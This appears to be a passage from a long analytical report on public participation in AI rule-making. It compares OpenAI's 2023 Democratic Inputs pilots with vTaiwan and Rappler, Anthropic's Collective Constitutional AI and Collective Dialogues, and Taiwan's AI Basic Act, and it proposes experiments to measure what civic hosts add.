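Many participants also wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three outcomes.

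The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, whereas the two requests it rejected or postponed would have let the model do something new. OpenAI could reasonably defend this because participants ranked responses to one prompt at a time, and someone who prefers a persuasive letter written for a single voter may not have considered what happens when a campaign sends a million of them. But the study gave participants no chance to consider this. They worked alone, and OpenAI did not show them the final proposals to ask whether these matched what they meant.

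This change is the closest example of traceable uptake in OpenAI's follow-up, with an old text, a new text and a stated reason. But it came from a survey of recruited individuals, not from either pilot, and OpenAI's account of the study does not credit vTaiwan, Chatham House or Rappler. If any of the ten grant projects influenced the method, it was probably the Case Law project, which Kevin Feng of the University of Washington presented alongside Lee in April 2024. Feng's team collected example questions and expert judgments about them, because a broad rule such as "consider both sides" leaves it unclear what to do in a country with four parties.

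OpenAI also applied only part of Rappler's lesson about language. Participants gave their reasons in writing, which avoided speech recognition errors, and they could use their native language. But they had to be able to read English, which would exclude many of the people for whom Rappler had added spoken sessions.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI released the criteria that participants had scored and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria for a good response. One version keeps the full range of usable opinions, including conflicting ones. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and its creators warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

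One prompt resembles the question that the youth group and the Taiwanese group had discussed. In it, a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the model to point out the drawbacks for women. Under the short version, the model should use a neutral, culturally sensitive tone and mention how polygyny affects gender equality. This is close to the position that the youth group seemed to favor in its votes, that local customs should affect how the model answers but the answer should still cover women's rights.

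The researchers then tested whether the criteria could predict what people prefer. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study, to rank new responses. People preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. Hitzig and colleagues present the dataset as a research tool and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They do not describe any rule changes.

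Two months later, OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public feedback had led to many changes since the first version, and it listed "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" among the sources of that feedback. It did not say which changes came from which efforts. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

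OpenAI now consults more people before deciding, but it still makes the decisions itself. This conflicts with the best-supported point of agreement at vTaiwan's meeting in Taipei, where several speakers argued that AI companies should not decide whether an output is biased.

### OpenAI's own answer on local culture

OpenAI (2025) answered the question about rights and local culture in its October 2025 version of the Model Spec. Under this version, localisation in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, except where the law requires it. Guidelines are the lowest level of rule and cover matters such as tone and style, which ChatGPT may therefore adapt to a country. Truthfulness and objectivity rank higher, so they should not vary by country.

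Much of this fits the youth group's votes, which favoured respect for local traditions but not different answers on women's rights. The exception for local law does not fit them, because most of the young people who voted did not want ChatGPT to obey the laws of countries that disregard human rights. Tai Yu-hui had raised the same problem in Taipei when she spoke about Chinese censorship.

As a partial safeguard, OpenAI commits to being open about significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour because of local law, especially changes that affect fundamental human rights. This would help users find out that an answer had been censored, but it would not give them the missing answer.

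Nothing in the rule indicates that it came from the pilot. A company selling one product in many countries would have reached a similar rule on its own, and one of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". Where the young people's majority view conflicted with the company's legal interests, the company's interests prevailed. OpenAI may have good reasons for the exception, since a company that breaks local law may have to leave the country, and users there would then lose the accurate answers too, but it has not presented that argument to the people it consulted.

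### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

In Taiwan, any influence of the results would most likely appear in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, also translated as the Fundamental Act. The National Science and Technology Council, the government's science agency, began planning the act in 2024 and published a draft on 15 July that year. The digital ministry took over in 2025, and parliament held public hearings and review meetings from April. Parliament passed the act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

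vTaiwan did consult on the law. As Yang and Bachmann reported, it held a roundtable with the Taiwan Network Information Center in December 2024. The timing left room for influence, because the draft was five months old and parliament would not vote for another year.

There is no sign that the roundtable changed the law's text. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' announcement, *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, describes consultation with industry, government and academia, expert meetings, talks between ministries, and visits to legislators, but does not mention vTaiwan. This omission is weak evidence that the roundtable had no effect, since a short announcement would not list every roundtable. Comparing the record of the meeting with the changes between the 2024 draft and the final law would be a better test.

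The act's content offers little evidence of whether the results influenced it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs lists seven principles in the act: sustainability and well-being, human control, careful data handling, security, explainability, fairness and accountability.

Participants in vTaiwan's 2023 consultation also wanted AI to be understandable and to respect privacy. Most sets of AI principles include both goals, so such general agreement can't show who influenced whom.

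The act omits or does not resolve the more specific results. It prohibits bias and discrimination in AI applications, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025), but has no provisions for enforcing its principles. Participants in vTaiwan's meeting had already agreed that bias was a problem. They disagreed about who should have the final say on whether an output is biased, and the act does not settle that question.

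One provision of the bill resembles a result from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' own assembly. The ministry says the government will see to "appropriate information disclosure or labeling of AI outputs", and about nine in ten assembly participants supported labels. The assembly met before the draft came out, and the ministry later took charge of the bill. The assembly may therefore have influenced the provision, but labels were already a common proposal, and the ministry's announcement does not mention the assembly.

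The parliamentary dispute that Focus Taiwan reported was over whether the act should name an authority for AI. The two opposition parties, which together had a majority, named the National Science and Technology Council. The ruling party objected that basic laws do not normally name an authority. The act also creates a national AI strategy committee, chaired by the premier, with scholars, industry representatives, heads of agencies and local government leaders. The reported membership does not include civic groups or members of the public.

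Because the act is so general, much of its practical effect will depend on later rules, such as the framework for classifying AI by risk that the digital ministry has been working on. A consultation on a draft of that framework would give participants a text to amend and an agency that could respond, neither of which vTaiwan had in 2023.

### The Philippines

Rappler said its participants' ideas should help Philippine lawmakers as well as OpenAI. In March 2023, six months before Rappler launched aiDialogue, Congressman Robert Ace Barbers filed a bill to create an AI development authority. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in June 2025. In the next Congress, Senator Pia Cayetano filed a new bill to regulate AI.

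The consultation did not influence the 2023 bill. It is hard to tell whether it influenced later bills, because Rappler's accounts of the pilot include the number of policy ideas but not their wording. The one draft whose subject is known concerned human oversight and liability. A bill might well cover both, but lawmakers could have taken them from the European Union's AI Act or from many other reports. To support a claim of influence, Rappler would need to publish its 95 ideas with dates, and a legislator or committee record would need to mention them.

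The strongest claim of a changed decision in the Philippines is still Don Kevin Hapal's. He says that unnamed local governments drew up policies after using aiDialogue. If he is right, the tool has had more effect on local governments than on OpenAI or the national legislature.

### The charge of open-washing

Critics of Democratic Inputs to AI could accuse OpenAI of open-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. They could say OpenAI spent $1 million on ten grants to give a democratic appearance to decisions it still makes alone.

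Jia-Wei Cui raised the charge himself when he introduced the September 2023 meeting, according to vTaiwan's transcript. He said the Taiwanese and British teams were both trying not to deserve it. He said they would involve OpenAI in later discussions as far as they could and publish their materials for researchers to use, and that the community would keep discussing the subject.

The first of these measures had already faltered because OpenAI sent nobody to the meeting. Publication worked better, since anyone can read what the participants said and compare it with what OpenAI later did. The community also returned to AI law the following year, as it had promised, but none of these measures obliged OpenAI to reply.

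Lee was fairly open about the company's motives in his April 2024 talk. He argued that no small group can be trusted to make the best choices for humanity, and that models need input from other cultures to be useful there. He also said that public input could build trust and keep models from crossing lines that would push legislators into "more severe action". Models that worked better in local markets would also bring in more paying customers. These motives help explain why a company would pay for the programme, but they don't settle whether it was for show, because a consultation that helps a company sell its product may still improve the product's rules.

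The dispute is partly about what "democratise" means. Lee separated four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people build with it, sharing the profits, and sharing the power to decide. He thought the last was probably the most important, because whoever holds that power can withdraw the others. For instance, a company can offer a free version of its chatbot and later cancel it. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that "democratized access to AI is the best path forward", and described this as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". This description does not distinguish between using AI and controlling it. Far more people have access to ChatGPT than in 2023, but the power to approve its rules has stayed inside the company.

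**Should a first trial be binding?** Ovadya and colleagues argue that giving a process power before it is good enough can be risky, because an authority may bind itself to a poorly made decision. The two pilots had many flaws, including Claude's impossible vote totals and Rappler's faulty transcripts. If OpenAI had promised in May 2023 to adopt all the results, it might have adopted one based on a transcription error.

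That is a good reason not to make the results of a first trial binding, but it does not excuse leaving participants without an answer. People gave their time partly because they hoped to influence the product, and organisers encouraged that hope. Cui told the Taipei meeting that OpenAI's developers, public relations staff and management could see the participants' views, and that the day's main purpose was to bring Taiwan's voice into ChatGPT. OpenAI had made clear in its call that it was not promising this.

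Taking part may add to the misunderstanding. OpenAI reported that participants in many of the ten projects became more hopeful, after deliberating, about the public's ability to help guide AI. OpenAI presented this as good news, and it would be if the public had gained some influence. Even when everyone involved is sincere, the critics have a point if a consultation raises people's confidence without giving them influence.

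An organiser can avoid most of this without making the recommendations binding, by saying beforehand which rule is open to change and afterwards accepting or rejecting each recommendation with a reason. OpenAI came closer to this in 2025, when it explained why it had rejected some popular requests. For the 2023 pilots it published general lessons. The charge of open-washing is too harsh if it means that OpenAI deceived its grant teams, because they could read the terms. It is fairer if it means that participants were, at best, given a hearing.

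### The Democracy Levels

The Democracy Levels describe this more exactly. Ovadya and colleagues borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Just as a driver hands over more and more decisions to the car, a "unilateral authority" hands over more and more decisions to a democratic system. One example of such an authority is a company that can set its model's rules without anyone else's approval. Each level adds a role for the public.

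The framework's authors do not rate the two pilots in their worked examples, but their definitions are clear enough to apply.

| Level | What it requires | Recursive Public | Rappler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority decides alone | OpenAI kept all its power over ChatGPT's rules | The same |
| 1 | Public input informs the authority's decision | Reached for lessons on method; no known effect on a rule | Reached for the lesson on speech recognition; no known effect on a rule |
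| 2 | The public produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the authority vetoes or amends it by a method or criteria fixed in advance | Not reached: votes and summaries, with no default | Not reached: drafts that still needed experts, with no default |
| 3 | The public's decision binds the authority if it is feasible | Not reached | Not reached |
| 4 | Agreed conditions automatically start a binding process | Not reached: OpenAI chose when to consult | Not reached: OpenAI chose when to consult |
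| 5 | The public also controls when and how to use such processes | Not reached, although participants proposed priorities | Not reached |

Both pilots aimed at level 1, which an authority reaches by taking the results into account in any way it likes. Input at this level can still affect a released model. Anthropic consulted a roughly representative group of Americans on principles for an AI system, used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues consider this arguably level 1. No equivalent clause in an OpenAI model is known to have come from Taiwan or the Philippines, so level 0 is the safer rating for both pilots' influence on ChatGPT's rules.

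The 2025 study can be placed at level 1 with more confidence, because public input led OpenAI to change the Model Spec's wording. It does not reach level 2 because the proposals did not take effect by default. OpenAI's reviewers weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data did not cover.

vTaiwan had worked at a higher level before. In the Uber case, the administration promised to turn all the consensus items into regulation. That was close to level 2, even though the government wrote the final rules. The same civic community, using much the same method, therefore had more power in 2015 than in 2023, and the difference lay in what the authority had agreed to do.

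The levels measure power, not quality. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, even though Meta did not design it to represent the public. The framework has a separate list of questions about quality, such as whether participants are representative and informed, whether their decisions are specific enough to carry out, and whether the authority has committed to the outcome.

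These questions show that OpenAI's reluctance was only one of the obstacles to level 2. A request that a company "consider" its energy use is too vague to adopt by default, and so is a draft that demands human oversight without saying which systems need it. To reach level 2, the pilots would have needed to produce a written rule that an engineer could test, and OpenAI would have needed to say in advance on what grounds it could refuse the rule.

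## What did ties to civic institutions add over online panels?

In 2023, while the two pilots were under way, an online exercise without a civic host produced written rules that engineers could test. Using a method they called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to choose rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Collective Dialogues, one of OpenAI's ten grant projects, recruited Americans to write guidelines on medical advice, vaccines and wars.

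Both were standalone online panels with better samples than vTaiwan or Rappler, and one of them changed a commercial model. The civic organisations reached some people a panel would probably have missed, and in Taiwan they also changed the question.

### How a panel's statements trained a model

Constitutional AI is a way of training a model to follow a constitution. A grader model compares two possible responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. The chatbot then learns from many such choices. Anthropic employees had written Claude's constitution themselves, and for this experiment they wanted one from people outside the company. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

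1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants voted on statements in Polis, starting from 21 seed statements. They had to cast 30 votes before adding their own.
3. Moderators cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and anything that training could not carry out.
4. Researchers ranked these by group-aware consensus, the Polis score that rewards support in every opinion group. They kept the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.
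5. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".
6. They trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test for stereotypes and did about as well in language and mathematics.

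Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) found no significant difference in how harmless people judged the models to be. Huang and colleagues, however, later reported a barely significant gap of 22 points in favour of Anthropic's constitution, on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. With a gap of that size, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution would win about 53 comparisons out of 100, so the public constitution made the model seem only slightly less harmless, if at all.

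### Guidelines with support across parties

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that the team ran three times, once for each subject. In each run, a first panel of 250 to 300 people read background material, wrote answers to open questions and voted on each other's answers. Each person could vote on only some of the hundreds of answers, so software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. The team picked answers with support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned them into draft clauses. Experts revised the draft, a second panel commented on it, and a third panel of 1,000 people voted on the result.

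Overall support was 75% for the medical policy, 78% for the vaccine policy and 81% for the policy on wars. Each policy had at least 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. In the medical policy, for example, 81% wanted the AI to make clear that it is not a doctor, but only 63% supported having it share research without giving a diagnosis.

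The votes show that most people would accept these policies, but not that they preferred them to other policies, because the final panel had no alternative to choose. OpenAI also reported that every session included a small group who thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Konya worked for Remesh, the company whose platform the team used, so replication by outsiders would be useful.

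| | Recursive Public | Rappler | Collective Constitutional AI | Collective Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,067 listed in three groups | 15 sessions by October, plus surveys | 1,002 | 1,500 to 1,600 in each of three runs |
| Recruitment | Networks, newsletters, direct contact | Events and readers | Survey company | Paid online panel matched to the census |
| Discussion | One meeting in Taiwan; elsewhere mostly votes | Small groups | None | Exchange of written answers |
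| Output | Votes and summaries | 95 draft ideas | A constitution and a trained model | Three policies with a public vote on each |

### Who took part

Anthropic considered recruiting roughly as vTaiwan does. It could have approached its own networks, or started with groups such as Black in AI and let members invite others. It chose a representative sample instead, as a manageable first step.

The best argument for vTaiwan's approach comes from the Taipei meeting, where a member of an immigrants' organisation explained why a statement that seemed to defend immigrants was prejudiced. A group that is 1% of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,000. In Anthropic's exercise, those ten could have voted against such a statement but could not have replied to it. Group-aware consensus would not have helped them much, because it protects the groups that Polis finds in the votes.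 Polis found only two, so ten people would have had little effect on either group's score.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It says the public model performed equally well or even better, but warns that the process lets the majority rule. That warning is too simple, because a statement needed support in both opinion groups, though small minorities could still be outvoted.

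Still, the panel did support one minority by backing a principle on disability that Anthropic's constitution had lacked. Panels can probably protect a minority when other people already sympathise with it and understand the problem, but they are less reliable when most people don't notice the problem, as with the statement about immigrants.

The panels were clearly more representative than the two pilots, but Anthropic's sample was less representative than its quotas suggest. To take part, people had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues assumed this would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of a product is a much easier requirement to meet. The survey company also could not balance the sample by race.

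Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method reaches only people who are online and comfortable with technology. Rappler intended its spoken sessions for people the method doesn't reach.

A host with civic or official ties can avoid a poor sample. Taiwan's digital ministry, for example, recruited mostly by random text message for its 2024 assembly. The gap in sample quality between the 2023 pilots and the online panels therefore had more to do with money and recruitment method than with having a host.

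### The question and the discussion

vTaiwan's volunteers knew which examples would mean something in Taiwan, so they could turn OpenAI's abstract question into concrete cases. This is good evidence for embedding, although some of the cases strayed from the subject.

Anthropic's exercise limited the subject more strictly. For instance, moderators removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution cannot give a model the means to do so. Participants had less freedom, but the remaining statements were in a form engineers could use.

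Collective Dialogues shows that a panel can also deal with concrete questions. Under one of its clauses, the AI should trust medical journals over a drug company when the two conflict. This clause is more specific than most of what Recursive Public's international group agreed on.

The Taipei meeting and Rappler's small groups allowed deeper discussion than the online panels because people could ask what someone meant, object and reconsider. Anthropic's participants never talked to each other, and Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced a more considered result. In Collective Dialogues, people read and judged each other's answers but did not talk. Most participants in Recursive Public did not talk to each other either, so having a civic partner did not guarantee deeper discussion.

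The online panels produced better measurements than the two pilots, whose published accounts give no before-and-after figures. Konya and colleagues asked some panel participants the same question before and after they took part. The share who thought the public had useful insights for guiding AI rose every time, and support for a policy rose after people had considered its clauses one by one. Some of the increase may have come from growing familiarity with the policy or a wish to please the organisers, and the team had no comparison group to rule this out.

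### Trust and language

In Collective Dialogues, 75% of participants said they tended to trust the process. The figure was 69% in the first panels, 76% in the second and 82% in the third, where people could see a finished policy. The participants were paid and had just read the organisers' explanation of what the process was for, so the figures may be somewhat high.

Neither pilot has a comparable number. Rappler found that people trusted sessions with a human moderator more, but that doesn't show how much they trusted Rappler as a host. In Taipei, participants gave vTaiwan an afternoon but doubted that OpenAI would listen, so they may have trusted the host without trusting the process as a whole.

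A host's reputation could also reduce trust. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that Americans have lost confidence in the federal government and technology executives, and cites a survey in which they trusted independent experts more than either to set limits on AI. A government partner that reassures people in one country might make people in another less trusting.

The case for ties to civic institutions is stronger on language. Rappler found errors in its transcription by working in Philippine languages. Both online panels recruited only Americans, so neither included a similar test.

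Companies can now reach many countries without a host. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The survey reached far more people and countries than either pilot, but it left out everyone who did not use Claude.

### Cost, speed and what lasted

Each run of Collective Dialogues took about two weeks, and recruiting participants cost between $9,544 and $12,000, or $6 to $8 a person. Those figures leave out staff time and the software, which already existed.

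Comparing whole grants is fairer. Collective Dialogues and Recursive Public each received $100,000 from OpenAI, or about $21 for each of the 4,700 participants in Collective Dialogues and $94 for each of the 1,067 in Recursive Public. The panel cost less per participant, but Recursive Public's grant also paid for new tools and a public meeting. Counting the unpaid work of vTaiwan's volunteers would widen the gap.

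Training a model on the results was much harder than collecting them. Anthropic's first attempts produced models that answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful earlier responses. The team was not sure it could have succeeded without the people who invented the training method. A civic group could run the same vote but would need a developer's help with everything after it.

The civic organisations remained active after the grant ended. vTaiwan held a roundtable on Taiwan's AI law the following year, and Rappler kept using its chat room for other consultations. Members of an online panel usually disperse, though organisers can sometimes bring them back, as OpenAI did after its 2025 study. Huang and colleagues also published their data and code, so other researchers can check how they turned the votes into a constitution. But former panel members have no organisation that can ask the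 company that consulted them what it did with their answers a year later.

### Who used the results

Anthropic added one principle from the public exercise to the constitution of Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anyone can trace the idea from a public vote to the constitution of a commercial product, but neither pilot has a comparable result.

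Collective Constitutional AI is strong evidence that a panel can influence a model, but the panel had help. Anthropic helped design the exercise, its staff trained the models, and everyone knew from the start which document the results might change. Civic embedding, as vTaiwan practised it in its best years, combined a tie to the public with a tie to the people who decide. Collective Constitutional AI had only the tie to the decision-maker, while vTaiwan and Rappler in 2023 had a tie to a public but none to the people making OpenAI's decisions.

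| | Decision-maker took part | Decision-maker made no commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Civic or official host** | Uber consultation: new taxi rules; Taiwan's 2024 assembly: some overlap with a law | Recursive Public and Rappler: no known change to a ChatGPT rule |
| **No such host** | Collective Constitutional AI: one principle in Claude 3 | Collective Dialogues: no known change to a ChatGPT rule |

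In these six cases, results had a visible effect, or at least overlapped with a decision, only where the decision-maker took part. Having a civic host made no obvious difference. But six cases can only suggest an explanation, and decision-makers tend to join consultations when they are already willing to change something.

The effect on Claude was also small. Anthropic itself chose which principle to add, and took only one from a constitution of 95 ideas. Its claim that the addition lowered stereotype bias is hard to check, because the published experiment changed the whole constitution at once. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether their model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained this way follow individual principles.

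In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the format of Claude's constitution. Earlier versions listed standalone rules, while the new one gives the reasons behind each principle, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). More than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. But according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), one of the reviewers, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that this was not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

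Anthropic has also begun conversations with religious, philosophical and cultural communities about the character of AI systems. The conversations include people from long traditions of moral thought, as a civic host might, but the company still chooses whom to ask and which of their ideas to use. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique, objects that a thorough company document can appear to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. This objection applies even if the public contributed one line of the document.

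### Why nobody can calculate the effect of a host

To estimate what a civic host adds, researchers would need two consultations that were alike in everything else. These four differed in almost everything:

- **Country.** Both panels were American. The embedded groups were in Taiwan and the Philippines, so any effect of the host is mixed up with differences between countries.
- **Question.** People agree more readily that a chatbot should be accessible than on whether its answers should follow local religious traditions.
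- **Recruitment.** Survey companies balanced the panels, while the civic bodies used networks and events.
- **Tools.** Even the two exercises that used Polis set different rules for adding statements.
- **Decision-maker.** Anthropic co-organised its exercise, and OpenAI sent nobody to Taipei.

Statistical adjustment can't separate the host's effect from the country's, because there were only two hosted exercises and two online panels, and both panels were in the same country. None of the exercises had a control group of similar people who skipped the consultation or did it without a host.

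Recursive Public came closest to a comparison within one project. Its Taiwanese group, hosted by vTaiwan, discussed the same question on the same platform as its youth group. But the youth group was global, and the two groups voted on different statements.

Hosts also choose which issues are deliberated. In its early years, vTaiwan took up an issue only if the responsible ministry agreed. Ministries presumably agreed most often when they were ready to act, so some of vTaiwan's success probably reflects the issues it accepted. A much larger collection of cases would have the same bias.

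### What other research finds about institutional ties

Political scientists have studied this question mainly through mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen to resemble the population who discuss an issue and make recommendations. Much of the recent work concerns climate policy. In *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025) studied cases in Belgium, Sweden and Ireland through interviews and an analysis of the recommendations. They emphasise the need for strong political commitment and close links to the political process.

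In *Embedding deliberation*, Willis and colleagues (2024) argue that mini-publics should be a routine part of existing policy bodies and be given specific problems. They ran one with the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government. Carnegie UK similarly considers permanent mini-publics in parliaments desirable and feasible, but only under certain conditions, including political leadership.

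This research supports the view that deliberations tied to decision-makers have more influence. It is weaker evidence that the tie causes the influence, because a government keen to act may both set up a mini-public and follow its advice. For example, *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?* finds that social democratic governments in Europe are more likely to choose designs in which citizens write their own recommendations. If those recommendations have more influence, the cause could be the design or the government's politics.

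Individuals also matter. Thompson (2025), in *Agency, Institutional Design and Deliberative Mini-Publics*, studied 14 mini-publics at different levels of Australian government and found that advocates, where they were involved, strongly influenced design and outcomes. vTaiwan's record may owe a good deal to Audrey Tang, and another institution could copy the four stages of the process more easily than it could find someone comparable.

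Influence on policy is hard to measure. In *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis*, Poole and Elstub propose tracing each recommendation through the policy process. This would avoid crediting a consultation with a whole law when only one clause resembles what participants wanted.

In July 2026, researchers from the University of Sheffield, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the ISWE Foundation launched a proposal for a "citizens' track" in global AI governance. Its executive summary, the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls for "docking points", where governing bodies commit to hear and consider the results of public deliberations. Recursive Public lacked a body to respond to its results, and docking points would supply one. Connected by Data (2026) released a book of more than 80 cases alongside the proposal. The proposal describes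 the evidence for participation as clear, but cases gathered by supporters can show that participation can work without showing how often it does.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for more distance from those in power, through a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her concern is reasonable because an organisation that commissions a deliberation can steer it, as Taiwan's digital ministry could when it asked its assembly about the ministry's own evaluation centre. The two proposals are compatible if an independent body sets the question and runs the discussion, and the authority's only role is to respond.

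### An experiment that could separate the effects

A small experiment could test whether a civic host increases participants' trust. Researchers would invite people at random in one country and randomly assign them to groups of ten. A civic body would run the sessions for half the groups and a research firm would run the rest, using the same question, reading material, software and session length. The civic body would have to be genuinely involved in its sessions so that nobody is deceived.

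Collective Dialogues offers a baseline of 75% trust. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 250 independent people on each side. But members of a group influence each other's answers. If answers within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the number rises by a factor of 1.45, to about 363. Allowing for one person in ten to drop out, 400 people on each side would be enough, or 800 in all. Detecting a rise of only five points would take more than four times as many.

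That experiment could not measure uptake because a decision-maker responds to a consultation as a whole. If 400 people produce one set of recommendations, they count as a single case. Researchers would need many separate decisions to measure uptake.

They could ask 64 local authorities in one country, each about to write rules for a chatbot that answers residents' questions. Every authority would publish a draft first. Researchers would then assign the authorities at random to four groups:

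| | Authority promises a written answer to each recommendation | No promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Civic host** | 16 authorities | 16 authorities |
| **Online panel without a host** | 16 authorities | 16 authorities |

This design separates the two ties that the 2023 exercises mixed together. Each consultation would have 50 randomly invited residents, 3,200 in total. A civic host could add up to ten people from affected groups, since finding them is part of a host's job, but researchers would exclude them when comparing trust. Several organisations should act as hosts so that one unusually good team does not determine the result.

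The main outcome would be whether at least one recommendation had changed the rules after a year. Two researchers who did not know which group an authority belonged to would compare the draft with the final text and trace each recommendation, as Poole and Elstub suggest. Other outcomes would include:

- whether engineers judge the recommendations specific enough to test on a model
- whether affected groups think the final rules deal with their concerns
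- whether residents who did not take part trust the result
- how many participants come back six months later

If 10% of consultations without a host changed a rule and 40% of those with one did, 32 authorities with a host and 32 without would be enough to detect the difference. The same numbers apply to the promise of an answer, because each comparison uses all 64 authorities. Both percentages are guesses, because nobody has a reliable baseline. If the true figures were 20% and 40%, each group would need about 82 authorities. Testing whether a host helps only when the authority has also promised to answer would take roughly four times as many authorities as either comparison alone.

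The authorities would have to accept random assignment, and those that agreed would probably be more open to public input than most. The result would also apply most directly to local government. An AI company makes fewer decisions of this kind, but it could run a smaller version by publishing several draft rules for its model and randomly assigning each to a civic host or a panel.
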